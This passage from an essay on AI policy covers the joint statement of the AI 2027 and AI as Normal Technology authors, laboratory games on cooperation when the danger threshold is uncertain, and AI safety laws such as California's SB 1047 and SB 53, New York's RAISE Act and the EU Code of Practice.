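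People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from late 2025, is a joint statement by both essays' writers, whom the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought together. It lists eleven points of agreement, including that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. It also says governments should build the expertise to follow the industry and watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement.

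No capability threshold appears on the list, and another point on it suggests why one would be hard to agree on. Both sides thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on nearly all the standard tests by 2027 or 2028. But Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores reveal little about whether a model can do the job in practice, while the *AI 2027* writers treat some of the tests as important evidence. A trigger based on those scores would fire soon under either forecast, and half the signatories would call it a false alarm.

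### Cooperating when nobody knows where the danger starts

Even people who agree about the odds can fail to act together if they don't know where the danger begins. Economists have studied this in laboratory games about climate change, where players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone, but each would prefer the others to pay.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an early version of this experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold, meaning how much the group had to contribute to avoid disaster, fear of missing it made cooperation nearly certain, since each player's contribution was worthwhile as long as the others did their part. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

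Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much players knew about the threshold for disaster. Groups of ten needed 150 poker chips between them to avoid disaster. When they knew the number, 80 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided disaster. With a range of 145 to 155, 40 percent of groups avoided it.

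Real warnings arrive after years of uncertainty, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning halfway through the game. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, the players paid into a common account, and if the total fell short, they lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew they needed $120. The others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a narrower range after the fifth round.

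| What the group knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

Only the precise warning seemed to help. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent was not statistically significant, though the precise warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half of the game. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached $132 ($22 each), the total that would have removed all risk.

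AI developers know far less than these players did. METR's estimate of how long a software task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that range doesn't include uncertainty about which length would be dangerous. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities of the different thresholds, and we usually don't know them for AI either. The players also all faced the same odds and the same loss, so the games leave out the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. But the players' promises were not binding, while a law could bind developers.

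Groups that signalled early that they were willing to contribute, and shared the burden fairly, coped better with uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final target. This is some support for a ladder of smaller triggers, although the players knew both targets exactly.

Negotiators can also agree on a line and treat it as known. Governments did this with the 2°C limit on global warming, although, according to Hurlstone and colleagues, scientists had not identified that temperature as the point where danger begins. Within a year of agreeing to it in 2009, governments were discussing 1.5°C instead. An agreed number helps everyone coordinate, but the fear of crossing it will change what people do only if they believe in it.

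### What lawmakers accepted

Laws also offer evidence, because a bill passes only if enough people with different expectations prefer it to no law. They are an imperfect measure of what optimists and pessimists would accept, since lobbying, party politics and a governor's judgment all affect the outcome. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that found the public divided too, with 48 percent worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent optimistic or excited.

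| Measure | Outcome | Who sets the thresholds | Power to keep a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Each developer, in its own safety plan | Barred release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| California, SB 53 | Became law in September 2025 | Each large developer, in a public framework | None beyond what the developer's framework promises |
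| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature passed it in June 2025; governor signed it that December on condition of amendments | Each large developer | The legislature's version had a ban like SB 1047's; the amendments followed SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Each signatory, using measurable levels of capability and a safety margin | Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |

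SB 1047 was the nearest thing to a law built on if-then commitments. According to Transformer, it would have required companies to write and keep their own commitments, without dictating what those were. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Both chambers preferred the bill to nothing, but Newsom, who had a veto, did not, so the bill passed two-thirds of the overlap test.

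Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which took no position on particular bills. They recommended "trust but verify": public information about models, outside assessment, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harm after release. They wanted policies that would generate evidence, because the science of testing AI was too immature to settle much. SB 53 followed that approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds, and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

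SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act closely match the common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. They also fit Karnofsky's observation that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. By 2025 most leading developers had published a framework, so requiring one added little to their costs, while the ban on release would have added a great deal.

This kind of law gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own promises. Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law probably didn't cause that change, because Karnofsky had been arguing for it since February 2025, but other companies will face the same incentive whenever they revise their frameworks.

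The EU Code goes further than the American laws because signatories must define the levels of risk they will not accept and hold back if a model exceeds them. Each company still chooses its own levels and judges whether a model exceeds them. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models, but can propose their own way of doing so.

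American federal policy has not produced a common threshold. After cancelling the rule on reporting large training runs, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was far more severe than anything in SB 53, but it followed a report about one company's filters, not the crossing of a threshold announced beforehand. Optimists have reason to fear this sort of intervention because it comes suddenly and companies cannot plan for it. In the first negotiation above, a 1 percent chance of something similar was enough for the optimist to accept an early trigger.

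Transformer also argued for settling the framework in advance. If lawmakers wait until a model crosses a tripwire and then take two years to legislate, they may be too late. Recent estimates put open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking. With that lag, anyone could download an open model with the same capability well over a year before the law passed.
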